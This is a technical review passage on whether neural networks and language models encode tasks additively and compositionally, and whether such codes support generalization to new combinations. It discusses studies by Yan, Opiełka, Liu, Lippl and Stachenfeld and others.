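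These corrections can change conclusions. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and found a correlation of 0.86 between uncorrected CKA and the language model's ability. After correction, the correlation was 0.45. For a measure based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation was about 0.85 both before and after correction.

The shuffling must also preserve the grouping of the data, as Gröger and colleagues point out. Our four tasks have 50 prompts each, which gives 200 codes and 19,900 pairs. If an analyst shuffles the prompts individually, this apparently large sample will make almost any consistent difference between tasks appear significant, including one caused by the wording of a single task. To test whether the tasks share parts, the analyst must keep each task's prompts together and shuffle the task labels. That leaves only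 three different arrangements, however many prompts there are.

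## What trained networks show about the codes of related tasks

In 2019, a team of neuroscientists applied a version of the subtraction test to recurrent networks that had learned 20 tasks. They also added and subtracted the instructions for which task to perform, and checked how a network responded.

### Adding and subtracting instructions

The tasks came from experiments on working memory and decision-making, many of them done with monkeys. In the "go" task, the subject sees a stimulus and must respond in its direction when given a signal. In "anti", the subject must respond in the opposite direction. In "delayed go" and "delayed anti", the stimulus disappears before the signal, so the subject must remember it.

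Each network had 256 recurrent units. Its inputs were the stimuli and one unit per task, which was on when the network had to perform that task. These units did not encode how the tasks were related, so training could have produced 20 unrelated codes.

The team took the average activity near the end of the stimulus as each task's code. The vector from "go" to "delayed go" was very similar to the one from "anti" to "delayed anti", and this held across 20 networks. The evidence was a plot of two principal components, which is weaker than it looks because four codes can vary in three directions. For the second of the two invented codes for copying and reversing in the previous section, addition misses by 3.60, but such a plot would show a perfect square because the error lies entirely in the missing direction.

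The behavioural test was better. The team switched on several task units at once, or gave a unit the value −1 instead of 1, and measured how well 40 networks performed "delayed anti":

| Task units | Performs "delayed anti"? |
|---|---|
| delayed anti | Yes |
| anti | No |
| anti + delayed go | No |
| anti + delayed go − go | Yes |

An additive code explains why the subtraction is necessary. Suppose "go" has the vector g, "anti" is g plus a vector for the opposite direction, and "delayed go" is g plus a vector for memory. The sum of "anti" and "delayed go" then contains g twice, and subtracting "go" removes the extra copy. Each task unit affects the network through a fixed set of connection weights, so the test shows that the networks learned weights that combine in this way.

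The same arithmetic worked for a decision task in which the network had to attend to one of two stimuli, but it failed for matching tasks. In these, the network must determine whether two stimuli are the same, or whether they belong to the same category, and respond either to a match or to a mismatch. Adding "category match" to "mismatch" and subtracting "category mismatch" should give "match", but the networks couldn't perform the match task with this combination. So a network can have an additive code for some families of tasks and not for others, even when the tasks in each family seem to share parts in the same way.

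The team also found that the units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of the tasks. Disabling a cluster harmed some tasks more than others. Clustering is a separate property from having an additive code, because rotating the whole code would mix the clusters but leave every parallelogram intact. Across 256 networks with different settings, clustering depended most on the function that converts a unit's input into its activity. More than 80% of the networks that used one of two such functions had over five clusters, while about 80% of those that used one of two other functions had only two, the lowest number the method allowed.

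### Tasks as hidden variables

The neuroscientists told their networks which task to perform, but a language model usually has to infer the task from examples, so its code must also represent uncertainty about the task. Yan and colleagues studied this in small transformers by treating the task as a hidden variable that generates the whole sequence. In one experiment, each task was a biased six-sided die and the sequence was a series of rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain over six symbols, a table giving the probabilities of the next symbol for each current symbol. A third used linear regression, where the network saw input-output pairs and had to predict the next output.

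They tested four properties of the code:

1. Stability: after a long context, the code depends only on the task and the current token.
2. Additivity: the task and the token make separate contributions, which add up.
3. Interpolation: after a short context, the task part is a weighted average of the task vectors.
4. Bayesian weights: the weights are the correct probabilities of the tasks given the context.

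For example, suppose three dice are equally likely at first and roll a six with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After two sixes, their likelihoods are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by the total gives the belief state over tasks, with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The task part of the code should then be 0.66 times the first task vector plus 0.24 times the second and 0.11 times the third.

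With three tasks, stability held well. The task and the current token left at most 8.4% of the variance unexplained at the end of the context, in any of the layers reported. Additivity depended on the layer. The table shows how much of the variation explained by task and token came from their interaction, which a sum can't capture:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
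| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

The two experiments differ in what the network has to predict. Once we know which die is in use, the last roll doesn't help predict the next one. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the combination of chain and current symbol. For example, after A, one chain may usually produce B and another C, while after D the first usually produces C and the second B. Layers near the output have to represent this prediction. In the last layer, the network's own prediction accounted for 86% of the variance that remained after adding separate contributions from task and token.

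The near-zero interaction in the first two layers isn't good evidence for additivity either, because the task label explained little there beyond what the token and the final prediction explained. Layer 2 provides better evidence, because the task made a large contribution of its own there and the interaction was still only 0.019. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would have concluded that the network doesn't combine task and token by addition, although it does so a few layers earlier.

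The fit of the interpolation formula has to be compared with a baseline, because the formula also includes the contribution of the current token. In layer 3 of the Markov-chain network, the weighted average of the task vectors explained 90% of the variance, but random vectors of the same length explained 58%. The difference was larger for the weights, which predicted the correct probabilities of the tasks with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.16 for the random vectors. Yan and colleagues also recovered the task vectors without task labels, by removing the effect of the current token and clustering the remaining codes.

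They then tested whether the networks use these vectors. They replaced the task part of the code with a randomly chosen mixture of the task vectors and compared the output with the same mixture of the tasks' correct predictions. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. It fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. The controls for Markov chains used the same plane but changed which point in it stood for which task:

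| Edit | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Task vectors rotated by 30 degrees | 0.075 |
| Steering to the most likely task only | 0.092 |
| Task vectors rotated by 60 degrees | 0.112 |
| Two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| All three assigned to the wrong task | 0.198 |

The edit therefore depends on the particular vectors, not just the plane they span. This dependence isn't very precise, since vectors 30 degrees off worked almost as well.

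### When a task has no fixed vector

In the experiment with strings of 20 brackets mentioned in the previous section, the codes depended on more than the number of brackets still open, which would be a natural summary of the context. Yan and colleagues compared codes after the same number of brackets and found that the number still open left between 58% and 84% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The exact sequence of brackets so far left only 2% to 4% unexplained. A classifier given just two numbers computed linearly from the code could tell apart all 35 possible openings of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy.

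So the code records the brackets and changes with each one, instead of settling at a fixed vector for the task. Averaging it over many positions would produce a vector that doesn't correspond to anything the network represents. Whether the network keeps more than it needs to predict the next bracket depends on its training data. If all 16,796 possible strings were equally common, the count and the position in the string would be enough. A network that had memorized a smaller set of strings would need the full sequence to identify the right one.

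A failure of stability can also come from the analysis. Yan and colleagues trained networks on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last five. Analyzing the codes using only the current symbol left 77% of the variance unexplained, but using the last five symbols reduced this to 2%. The properties mostly held for chains that depend on up to ten symbols, provided the analysis used the right number. If a task vector and a token vector don't add up to the code, an analyst should therefore check whether the code depends on more than one token before ruling out addition.

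### Tasks that were not in the training data

A network can't have a ready-made vector for a task it has never encountered. It could represent the new task as a mixture of old ones or work out the task's statistics from the context. To see which it does, Yan and colleagues trained networks on three major tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the other 10%.

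With few minor tasks, the networks' predictions were closest to those of an ideal observer who knows only the training tasks. As the number of minor tasks grew, the predictions became closer to ones based on the statistics of the current context, with the change coming at about 150 minor tasks for Markov chains. This change was mainly due to the amount of data per task. When Yan and colleagues kept that amount constant by giving the minor tasks a larger share of the data, networks with up to 256 minor tasks continued to rely on the training tasks.

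As the number of minor tasks grew, the codes for new tasks moved out of the plane of the three major task vectors. Two random subspaces are almost perpendicular in 128 dimensions anyway, so Yan and colleagues tracked during training the directions that mattered most for predicting new Markov chains. The overlap between these directions and the plane was five to nine times the chance level at first, then fell to chance as the network learned to handle new tasks.

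They also suppressed each subspace in turn. The table gives the percentage of the benefit from context that the network lost.

| Experiment | Task plane: major tasks | Task plane: new tasks | Other subspace: major tasks | Other subspace: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 |
| Regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 |

Suppressing random directions caused losses of no more than 3%. Some losses exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted between 1.5 and 2.5 times the targeted component, which made the predictions worse than predictions made with no context. Subtracting this much produces codes unlike any the network normally produces, so the contrast between the columns is more informative than the sizes of the losses.

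The networks could not have built new tasks out of parts shared with familiar ones, because the researchers drew each die or chain independently, leaving no common parts to reuse. Three centred task vectors span only two dimensions, whereas a six-sided die has five free probabilities, so points in that plane can't accurately describe most new dice. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Still, the statistics of a new Markov chain predicted where its code fell within the plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside it. The networks apparently represented which familiar tasks a new task resembled, as well as the new task's own statistics.

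### Twelve language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. For five of these, they checked which task vector had the largest weight in the code. After one example, that vector matched the right task 18% to 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After four examples it matched at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it always did.

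These results are weak evidence of whether a model can do the task. In Llama 3 8B, the median accuracy on the 12 tasks was 0.08, yet the code identified the task every time. The tasks are easy for a model of this size, so the low accuracy may partly reflect the scoring, which counted only the first token of the answer.

For each task, the researchers also made an unnatural variant, such as repeating the input word or spelling the answer backwards. At the layer where the 12 task vectors best explained the ordinary tasks, they explained between 51% and 70% of the variance for those tasks. For the unnatural variants, they explained at most 12% in every model except Gemma-3-4B, where they explained 41%. Yan and colleagues don't explain this exception. Gemma's task vectors also explained 38% of the variance for ordinary prose that contained no task, so a large component shared by all of Gemma's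 codes may account for most of the exception.

In another test, the prompt listed statements by someone with a particular personality, and the task was to continue in character. For one of the three personalities tested, the weight of the right personality in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. But the early weights describe only a small part of the code. After 16 statements, when the weight was 0.60, the three vectors together explained only 16% of the variance.

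When the researchers mixed statements from two personalities, the weights closely followed the proportions, with a correlation of 0.985. The model could be representing a blend of the two characters or uncertainty about which one is speaking. Any additive code for tasks has the same ambiguity, because the average of the vectors for "translate" and "upper case" points in the same direction as their sum. If the average stands for "one of these tasks, but it isn't clear which", a network needs some other way to represent "do both", such as a longer vector or separate vectors for the parts of a two-step task. The steering experiments in the small transformers tested only mixtures that stood for uncertainty, and Yan and colleagues did not steer the language models.

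### The same task in different formats

The prompts for the 12 word tasks all had the same layout, so those results can't show whether a task keeps its code when the layout changes. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with 1,050 prompts and four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using the function vectors and concept vectors from the previous section. In the largest Llama model, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven different relations. Function vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. If a high cosine were taken as a sign of a shared task, finding opposites and translating would count as the same task, while finding opposites in two formats would count as unrelated tasks.

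Concept vectors instead grouped the prompts by relation, though they retained some information about format (average cosine 0.55 within a question type). Similarity between concept vectors is therefore better evidence of a shared relation, but their attention heads were chosen using RSA because they grouped prompts this way.

A large format component could hide a small relation component, as case hid operation in the previous section's example, so the near-zero cosine across formats doesn't show that the model has a separate code for each combination of relation and format. Suppose the format accounts for 90% of a function vector's squared length. Two relations in the same format would then have a cosine of about 0.90, while the same relation in two formats with perpendicular vectors would have a cosine of at most 0.10, even if its relation vector were identical in both.

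The steering experiments give some indication of what the vectors contain. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of translation from English into French. The models tended to continue translating. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation and recorded which tokens became more likely. This table shows the largest changes, in percentage points, for one prompt about opposites that ended with "salty":

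| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31; "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", which means the function vector from French prompts produced an opposite in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket that begins answers in that format. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French answers almost as likely as those from French prompts did. One explanation is that function vectors contain a general component for answering in a foreign language, and the translation examples in the prompt determine which language. Such a component would be reusable, but the experiment didn't isolate it.

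Function vectors generally had the larger effect when the format matched, and concept vectors were more consistent across formats. But concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation already present in the context rather than introduce one. The researchers also copied the outputs of attention heads from one format into another, and the heads with the largest effects were again those that make up the function vectors. The models therefore appear to use many of the same heads in each format, even though the heads' outputs differ.

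This makes similar codes weaker evidence of a shared task. Vectors that control the answer may be similar because of the format, while those that are similar because of the relation may have little effect on the answer. To show that two tasks share a part, an analyst needs to find a component of their codes that matches across formats and show that editing it changes the answers to both tasks.

### Predicting when a model learns composite tasks

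Similar codes may still be useful for prediction. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training, using about 20 saved copies of each. They wrote 53 simple tasks and built 38 composite ones by applying simple operations in sequence. One composite puts a verb in its "-ing" form and then in upper case, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another translates a Spanish word into English and spells the result backwards, so "hola" becomes "olleh".

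They represented each task by a vector and asked whether the learning curve of a composite task, its accuracy at each stage of training, could be predicted from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. They call these function vectors, but for eight of the nine models they are average hidden states at the last token of prompts the model answered correctly. The closeness of two task vectors is

K(v, v′) = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2σ²),

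which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls. For a held-out task, the predicted accuracy at time t is

â(t) = k (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t).

Here k lists the held-out task's closeness to each of the other tasks, K contains the closeness of every pair of those tasks, and y(t) lists their accuracies at time t. The prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' learning curves, and the weights stay the same throughout training because only y(t) changes. The term λI, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

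Across the nine models, the average R² of the predictions for 26 held-out composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the prediction for translating French into upper-case English had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 0.017. For translating English into upper-case French, the R² was only 0.51.

These R² values are squared correlations, so they measure whether the curves have the same shape and ignore their height. If the predicted accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the real ones are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the R² is a perfect 1 although the average error is 0.3. Most learning curves rise, so almost any rising curve would correlate with them. A fair baseline would be the average curve of all the other tasks, or a prediction made after shuffling which vector belongs to which task. Liu and colleagues report neither. Their one comparison is with predictions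 that use only the simple tasks:

| Model | R², all tasks | R², simple tasks | Error, all tasks | Error, simple tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.681 | 0.717 | 0.195 | 0.301 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.723 | 0.602 | 0.070 | 0.289 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.767 | 0.693 | 0.068 | 0.208 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.692 | 0.491 | 0.079 | 0.215 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.136 | 0.194 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.838 | 0.860 | 0.099 | 0.242 |

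Without the other composite tasks, the error rose in all nine models, by 0.135 on average, while R² fell only moderately in most of them and rose slightly in two. The full set contains tasks closely related to each held-out task. When "plural in upper case" is held out, for instance, the set still contains "plural in lower case" and "-ing form in upper case". So the good predictions may show only that related tasks have similar codes and develop at similar times.

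The worse predictions from simple tasks aren't evidence against composition, though. Suppose a model performs one step correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right 45% of the time, which is lower than any weighted average of the two accuracies. The curve of a composite task therefore needn't be a weighted sum of the curves of its parts, even if its code is the sum of their codes.

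Liu and colleagues also checked whether composite tasks were learned after their parts, counting a task as learned once accuracy reached a fixed threshold. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached the threshold no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both. Some tendency for composites to come later is expected whatever the codes look like, because a model can't write "RUNNING" without getting both the "-ing" form and the capitals right.

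### Is the code of a two-step task the sum of its steps?

None of the results so far answer this question for language models, but some come close. Liu and colleagues compared the vector of each composite task with the best weighted sum of the vectors of its parts. They used the cosine between the two as one of three criteria for choosing which layer to analyse and whether to use hidden states or attention heads, so they chose codes partly because they looked additive. They also let the weights differ between tasks, which makes a good fit easier. A stricter test would subtract the average code, use the same vector for "upper case" in every task, and predict the vectors of composite tasks left out of the fit.

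The unnatural task variants tested by Yan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Eight of the 12 variants were in effect two-step tasks, in which the model had to do the original task and then write the answer backwards or replace letters with similar-looking digits. If the second step only added a vector, the code should still contain the vector for the original task. Suppose the added vector is as long as the original one and perpendicular to all 12 task vectors, and there is as much noise as in the ordinary prompts. The 12 task vectors would then explain about 37% of the variance for the two-step variants in Qwen2.5-7B, or about 25% on average across all 12 variants, since the other four don't include the original task. The measured average was 11%, compared with 3% for ordinary prose.

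This suggests that little of the original task vector survives, but there are other explanations. The second step may add a longer vector than the first. The models may also have been unable to do some of the variants, in which case their codes are weak evidence of how a model represents a two-step task. Liu and colleagues dropped most composites that involved reversing a word because accuracy stayed at zero throughout training.

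Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that language models sometimes process two-step tasks compositionally, in two steps, and sometimes directly. When a model processes a task directly, its code may never contain the two steps separately, even if the model always gives the right answer.

Addition also ignores order, a limit that no measurement could remove. Translating "hello" into French and then taking the last letter gives "r", from "bonjour", but taking the last letter first leaves only "o" to translate. To distinguish the two orders, a network would need to bind each operation to its place in the sequence, as a tensor product representation binds words to roles. The successful arithmetic with "anti" and "delayed go" avoided this problem because responding in the opposite direction and waiting for a signal are properties of a single response and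 have no order.

The tasks of Liu and colleagues would allow a direct test. They combined each of four directions of translation with each of four operations (taking the first letter, taking the last letter, converting to lower case and converting to upper case), which gives 16 composites. An additive model fitted to all 16 codes would explain about 40% of their variance even if they were random, so the test should be to predict the code of each composite from the other 15. The lower-case tasks need separate treatment because only their inputs are in capitals, so a consistent "lower case" vector could reflect only the appearance of the prompt.

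## Whether compositional codes lead to generalization to new combinations

If the vectors for "translate into French" and "write in upper case" add, a network should be able to do both at once even if its training never paired them. This is the main practical reason to care whether a code is compositional. It works only if the network builds the code for the new pair in the same way as the codes for familiar pairs, and its later layers respond correctly to a vector they have never received. In the additive code for cats and dogs in the first section, "cats sleep" was [0.6, 1.4]. A network trained only on the other three phrases could give "cats sleep" a different vector, or give it that vector and still produce the wrong output.

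The tests on missing letter–position pairs don't settle whether compositional codes lead to generalization to new combinations, because the networks had trained on those pairs, which were missing only from the training data for the analyst's model.

### Lookup tables

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, used a task that involves little besides composition. A lookup table maps each three-bit string to another, with no pattern. If table g maps 000 to 010 and table c maps 010 to 101, then applying g and then c to 000 gives 101. A network has to memorize the tables, so the only skill it can generalize is chaining them.

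The researchers first designed a suitable code by hand. It had 29 units, with separate groups for the current table, the next table, the input string, the place in the output and the bits written so far. They trained a recurrent network on random strings to keep its hidden state in this form, then froze those weights and taught it eight tables one at a time. The network was right 96% of the time across the eight tables and all 64 two-table combinations, although it had never been trained on combinations of those tables. So a compositional code can lead to generalization, but here the training had also supplied the rule for moving from one table to the next.

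They then trained 50,000 recurrent networks on examples alone, holding back two of the eight inputs for each combination. On average, the networks got 19.6% of the held-back items right, compared with 4.6% for networks whose prompts named the wrong tables inconsistently. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. Retraining from the initial weights of one of the best networks gave much the same spread of results as retraining from those of one of the worst, so success seems to have depended on chance factors in training, such as the order of the examples.

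Even the successful networks may not have processed the prompts as combinations. When the researchers scrambled the names, so that "db", for example, always meant tables a and h, the results hardly changed. The networks apparently treated each two-letter name as a single label and learned its meaning separately. The held-back items were new inputs to familiar combinations. Liška and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that networks did not generalize well to combinations missing from training.

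### Guided and unguided networks

A year later, Baan, Leible and colleagues compared networks that did generalize on this task with networks that did not, in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019). All had the same architecture, a recurrent encoder and decoder joined by attention. For half of them, the training loss penalized the decoder's attention when it did not move through the input one item at a time.

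The hardest test used pairs of tables that had never appeared in any training combination. The five guided networks got between 69% and 97% of these right, and the five unguided ones between 0% and 6%. The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the table being applied at each step, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time:

| What the probe reads | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
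| Encoder's hidden state | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Decoder's update gates | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Decoder's reset gates | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The gates control how much of the old hidden state the decoder keeps. The main difference between the guided and unguided networks was whether the information identifying the table reached these gates. An analyst who probed only the encoder would have expected the two kinds of network to behave alike. The encoders did differ in how many units were needed to identify the table, with two enough in the guided networks and about 35 in the unguided ones.

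Swapping parts between networks gives better evidence of what mattered. When the researchers put a guided encoder into an unguided network, froze it and retrained the rest without guidance, accuracy on the new combinations was 2%. The decoder evidently didn't learn to use the guided encoder's codes in a way that generalized. A guided network with a frozen unguided encoder reached only 17%, even though its retraining included guidance. Generalizing well therefore required both a suitable encoder and a suitable decoder.

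### Codes that don't match

Two parts of a network can each have a consistent code and still fail to work together. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) divided 32 functions into two groups. Each function turned one of eight symbols into another. The training data included every function singly and chains of functions from the same group, while the test chains alternated between the groups. Another version of the task swapped the two kinds of chain.

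| Network | Trained within groups, tested across them | Trained across groups, tested within them |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Transformer | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Neural data router, a modified transformer | 0.75 | 0.34 |

All three were almost perfect on new examples of the kinds of chain they were trained on. Results varied widely between training runs around the averages of 0.75. About a third of the neural data routers and a fifth of the transformers scored above 95%, while others failed badly.

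To find out why, the researchers looked at the code for each symbol just before the output layer. For the symbol 6, they gave each function the input that makes it produce a 6, and compared the 32 resulting vectors by cosine similarity. In the successful networks, all the functions produced the same code, but in one that failed, each group of functions had its own code for 6. Functions in one group had never received the other group's code during training, so they couldn't use it. The output layer allows different codes for 6 because it only has to give 6 the highest score, which two quite different vectors can do.

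The same network's codes for the symbol 3 were only partly split. Some functions in one group produced a code for 3 that both groups could use, while others produced one that worked only within their own group. When the researchers chained two functions, the network's answers were right or wrong largely as expected from the clusters.

An analyst who tested this network only on familiar chains would have thought its codes were perfectly systematic. In a third version of the task, some functions followed functions from both groups during training, which encouraged the groups to share a code. The neural data router reached 100% only when 16 of the 32 functions did this and each received six of the eight symbols from both groups.

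### Structure only where training reached

McCoy and colleagues face this problem on a larger scale. They found compositional codes in almost every network they analysed, but many earlier studies had found that neural networks handle new combinations poorly. In 2020, for example, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

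One explanation is that networks develop compositional codes only for the combinations they have encountered. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is supposed to be close to the vector for "queen", and although later work has questioned this result, they assume it is true. Word2vec stores a list of vectors, so the pattern comes entirely from training. If the training text never contained "queen", the vector for "queen" would not fit the pattern, even though the vectors for other words could still fit it perfectly.

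This shows that a code can be compositional without generalizing. But a transformer, unlike a list, computes the code for "hedgehog" as an object with the same weights that it uses for other objects, so some of the structure should carry over. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to such networks. The mismatched codes for 6 suggest that these networks can also have compositional codes that don't generalize, since the networks with the mismatched codes also computed them, and their codes were consistent only within the combinations they were trained on.

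An analyst could test the explanation by leaving some filler–role pairs out of both the network's training and the TPR fit. Suppose the network's code for a new pair is far from the TPR's prediction. If replacing that code with the predicted one corrects the output, the error comes from how the network builds the code. If the output is still wrong, the later layers also contribute to the error.

### Communication games

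Andreas looked for a statistical relationship between compositionality and generalization in 100 teams of two networks. In each team, a speaker received two objects with two attributes each, such as colour and shape, and sent a short string of characters to a listener, which had to name all the attributes. A perfect answer earned a reward of 1, and a partly correct one earned less. A third of the possible combinations of objects never occurred in training.

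The codes in this experiment were the messages. Andreas calculated their TRE with a composition function that could depend on order.

Teams with lower TRE (more compositional codes) had a smaller generalization gap, which is the reward on familiar combinations minus the reward on new ones (r = 0.50). But these teams also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57), mostly because many of them had hardly learned to communicate. Their smaller gap therefore may not show that compositional codes help generalization.

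If a speaker always sends the same message, TRE is zero but the listener can only guess. The team might score 0.2 on both familiar and new combinations, for a gap of zero. A team that scores 0.9 on familiar combinations and 0.7 on new ones has a gap of 0.2 but is far better at the task. Judging teams by the gap therefore favours those that fail equally on both, and these teams also have low TRE.

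Both correlations remained among teams that earned more than 0.5 on new combinations, at 0.60 for the gap and 0.38 for the reward. Constant messages can't explain these correlations, although messages that ignore one or two attributes might. Low TRE wasn't necessary for good results, since two languages with TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 earned 0.61 and 0.59 on new combinations. A more informative test would use the reward on new combinations as the outcome and compare only teams that do equally well on familiar ones.

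### Homomorphism error

*Homomorphism error* is a more recent attempt to predict generalization from codes. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* defines it as the average of

d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)),

where Φ(e) is the code for an expression e at some layer, e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combination of two expressions, ⋆ is a fitted composition function and d is a distance, here the mean squared difference. As in Liu and Neubig's tests, the parts' vectors are the network's own codes. The error comes in two forms:

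- The modifier form measures how well the code for "jump twice" follows from the code for "jump", with a separate function for each modifier.
- The sequence form measures how well the code for "look then walk" follows from the codes for "look" and "walk", with a separate function for each connecting word.

The experiments used small transformers and artificial commands like those in SCAN. In the main experiment, training commands contained up to two actions, and test commands contained five to twelve. The test commands were therefore both new combinations and much longer, and greater length alone can cause failures.

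To see whether the error predicts accuracy, the researchers inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As they added more of these words, accuracy on the long commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The sequence error barely changed. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level gave an R² of 0.73 between modifier error and accuracy.

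But the noise could have caused both changes independently, in which case counting the meaningless words might predict accuracy just as well. The paper's other comparisons don't help much. Networks with one to ten layers had similar errors and similar accuracy. Networks trained only on single actions had higher errors and lower accuracy, but they had never encountered "then", so they were unlikely to do well on the longer commands. A more useful test would compare networks trained on the same data with the same amount of noise.

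The researchers also added the modifier error to the training loss. This reduced both forms of the error and improved accuracy on the long commands. The improvement was statistically significant across five random seeds (p = 0.023). An intervention on training is better evidence than a correlation, but it isn't clear what this one changed. The paper defines the code for "jump twice" as the average of the codes for its two words within the phrase. A composition function that receives both codes can simply average them, which would give an error of zero in any network, trained or not. The remaining error would then depend on how easily the function learns to average, which may vary with the size and spread of the codes.

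The extra loss could therefore have helped in some way unrelated to composition. Applying it to pairs of words that don't form a phrase would be a good control.

### What a perfect code can do

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, mathematically analysed the case where a network already has an ideal compositional code and only needs to learn how to use it. They considered a linear output layer trained on codes in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

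For inputs with two parts, a and b, the output for a combination in the training data has the form

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The last term lets the network memorize any answer. For a new combination, that term is missing because training never set it, so the output is just f₁(a) + f₂(b). The network can therefore generalize only if the right answer is a sum of one contribution from each part.

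Adding two hidden numbers meets this condition, but judging whether two items belong to the same class does not. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and the output should be positive for a match and negative otherwise. Any sum satisfies

output(A, C) + output(D, F) = output(A, F) + output(D, C).

Both outputs on the left should be positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible. If all four pairs are new, the network must get at least one wrong, however well its code represents the items. When inputs have three or more parts, the output can also include contributions from pairs of parts that occurred together in training, which makes some other tasks possible.

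Even when the answer is a sum, the network may get it wrong. Gradient descent spreads the output layer's weights over everything in the code that helps with the training data. If the code also has components specific to each combination, the network will rely on them to some extent, and they contribute nothing to a new combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one family of addition tasks, the network multiplies the correct answer for every new combination by

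m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S measures how strongly the code represents each part, and p is the number of values paired with every other value in training. The strengths of the two parts and their combination add up to one, so if S is 0.4, the combination has a strength of 0.2. With p = 1, m is then 0.67, and a new pair that should add up to 6 gets 4. With p = 3, m is 0.86 and the answer is about 5.1. The answer is always right only when S is 0.5, which leaves the combination with a strength of zero. A nearly additive code can therefore still give noticeably wrong answers.

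Biased training data can harm generalization more. In another task, each input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. Suppose each feature can indicate category 1 or 2, and training leaves out every case where feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. Always answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is then right for two thirds of the training data. This rule works whenever the features disagree in training and half the time when they agree, but it is always wrong on the missing cases. The networks in this analysis got either all or none of the missing cases right, depending on how strongly the code represents each part and each pair.

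Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar problems in ordinary image networks trained on pictures of digits and objects. The networks' answers to new addition problems were too close to zero, and larger training sets reduced this error. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. The researchers did not test language models.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a code must look like for a linear classifier trained on some combinations to recognize the parts of all the others. They also required the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on, a strict condition that they describe as an idealization. For parts with two possible values, they proved that the code must be additive and that the directions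 for different parts must be perpendicular. A code with these properties is also sufficient.

This result is compatible with the limits that Lippl and Stachenfeld found, because recognizing which parts are present is much easier than computing something from their combination. An additive code can be very efficient for recognition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that two combinations for each value of each part can be enough for perfect generalization. It also finds that being able to decode the parts does not by itself ensure such generalization.

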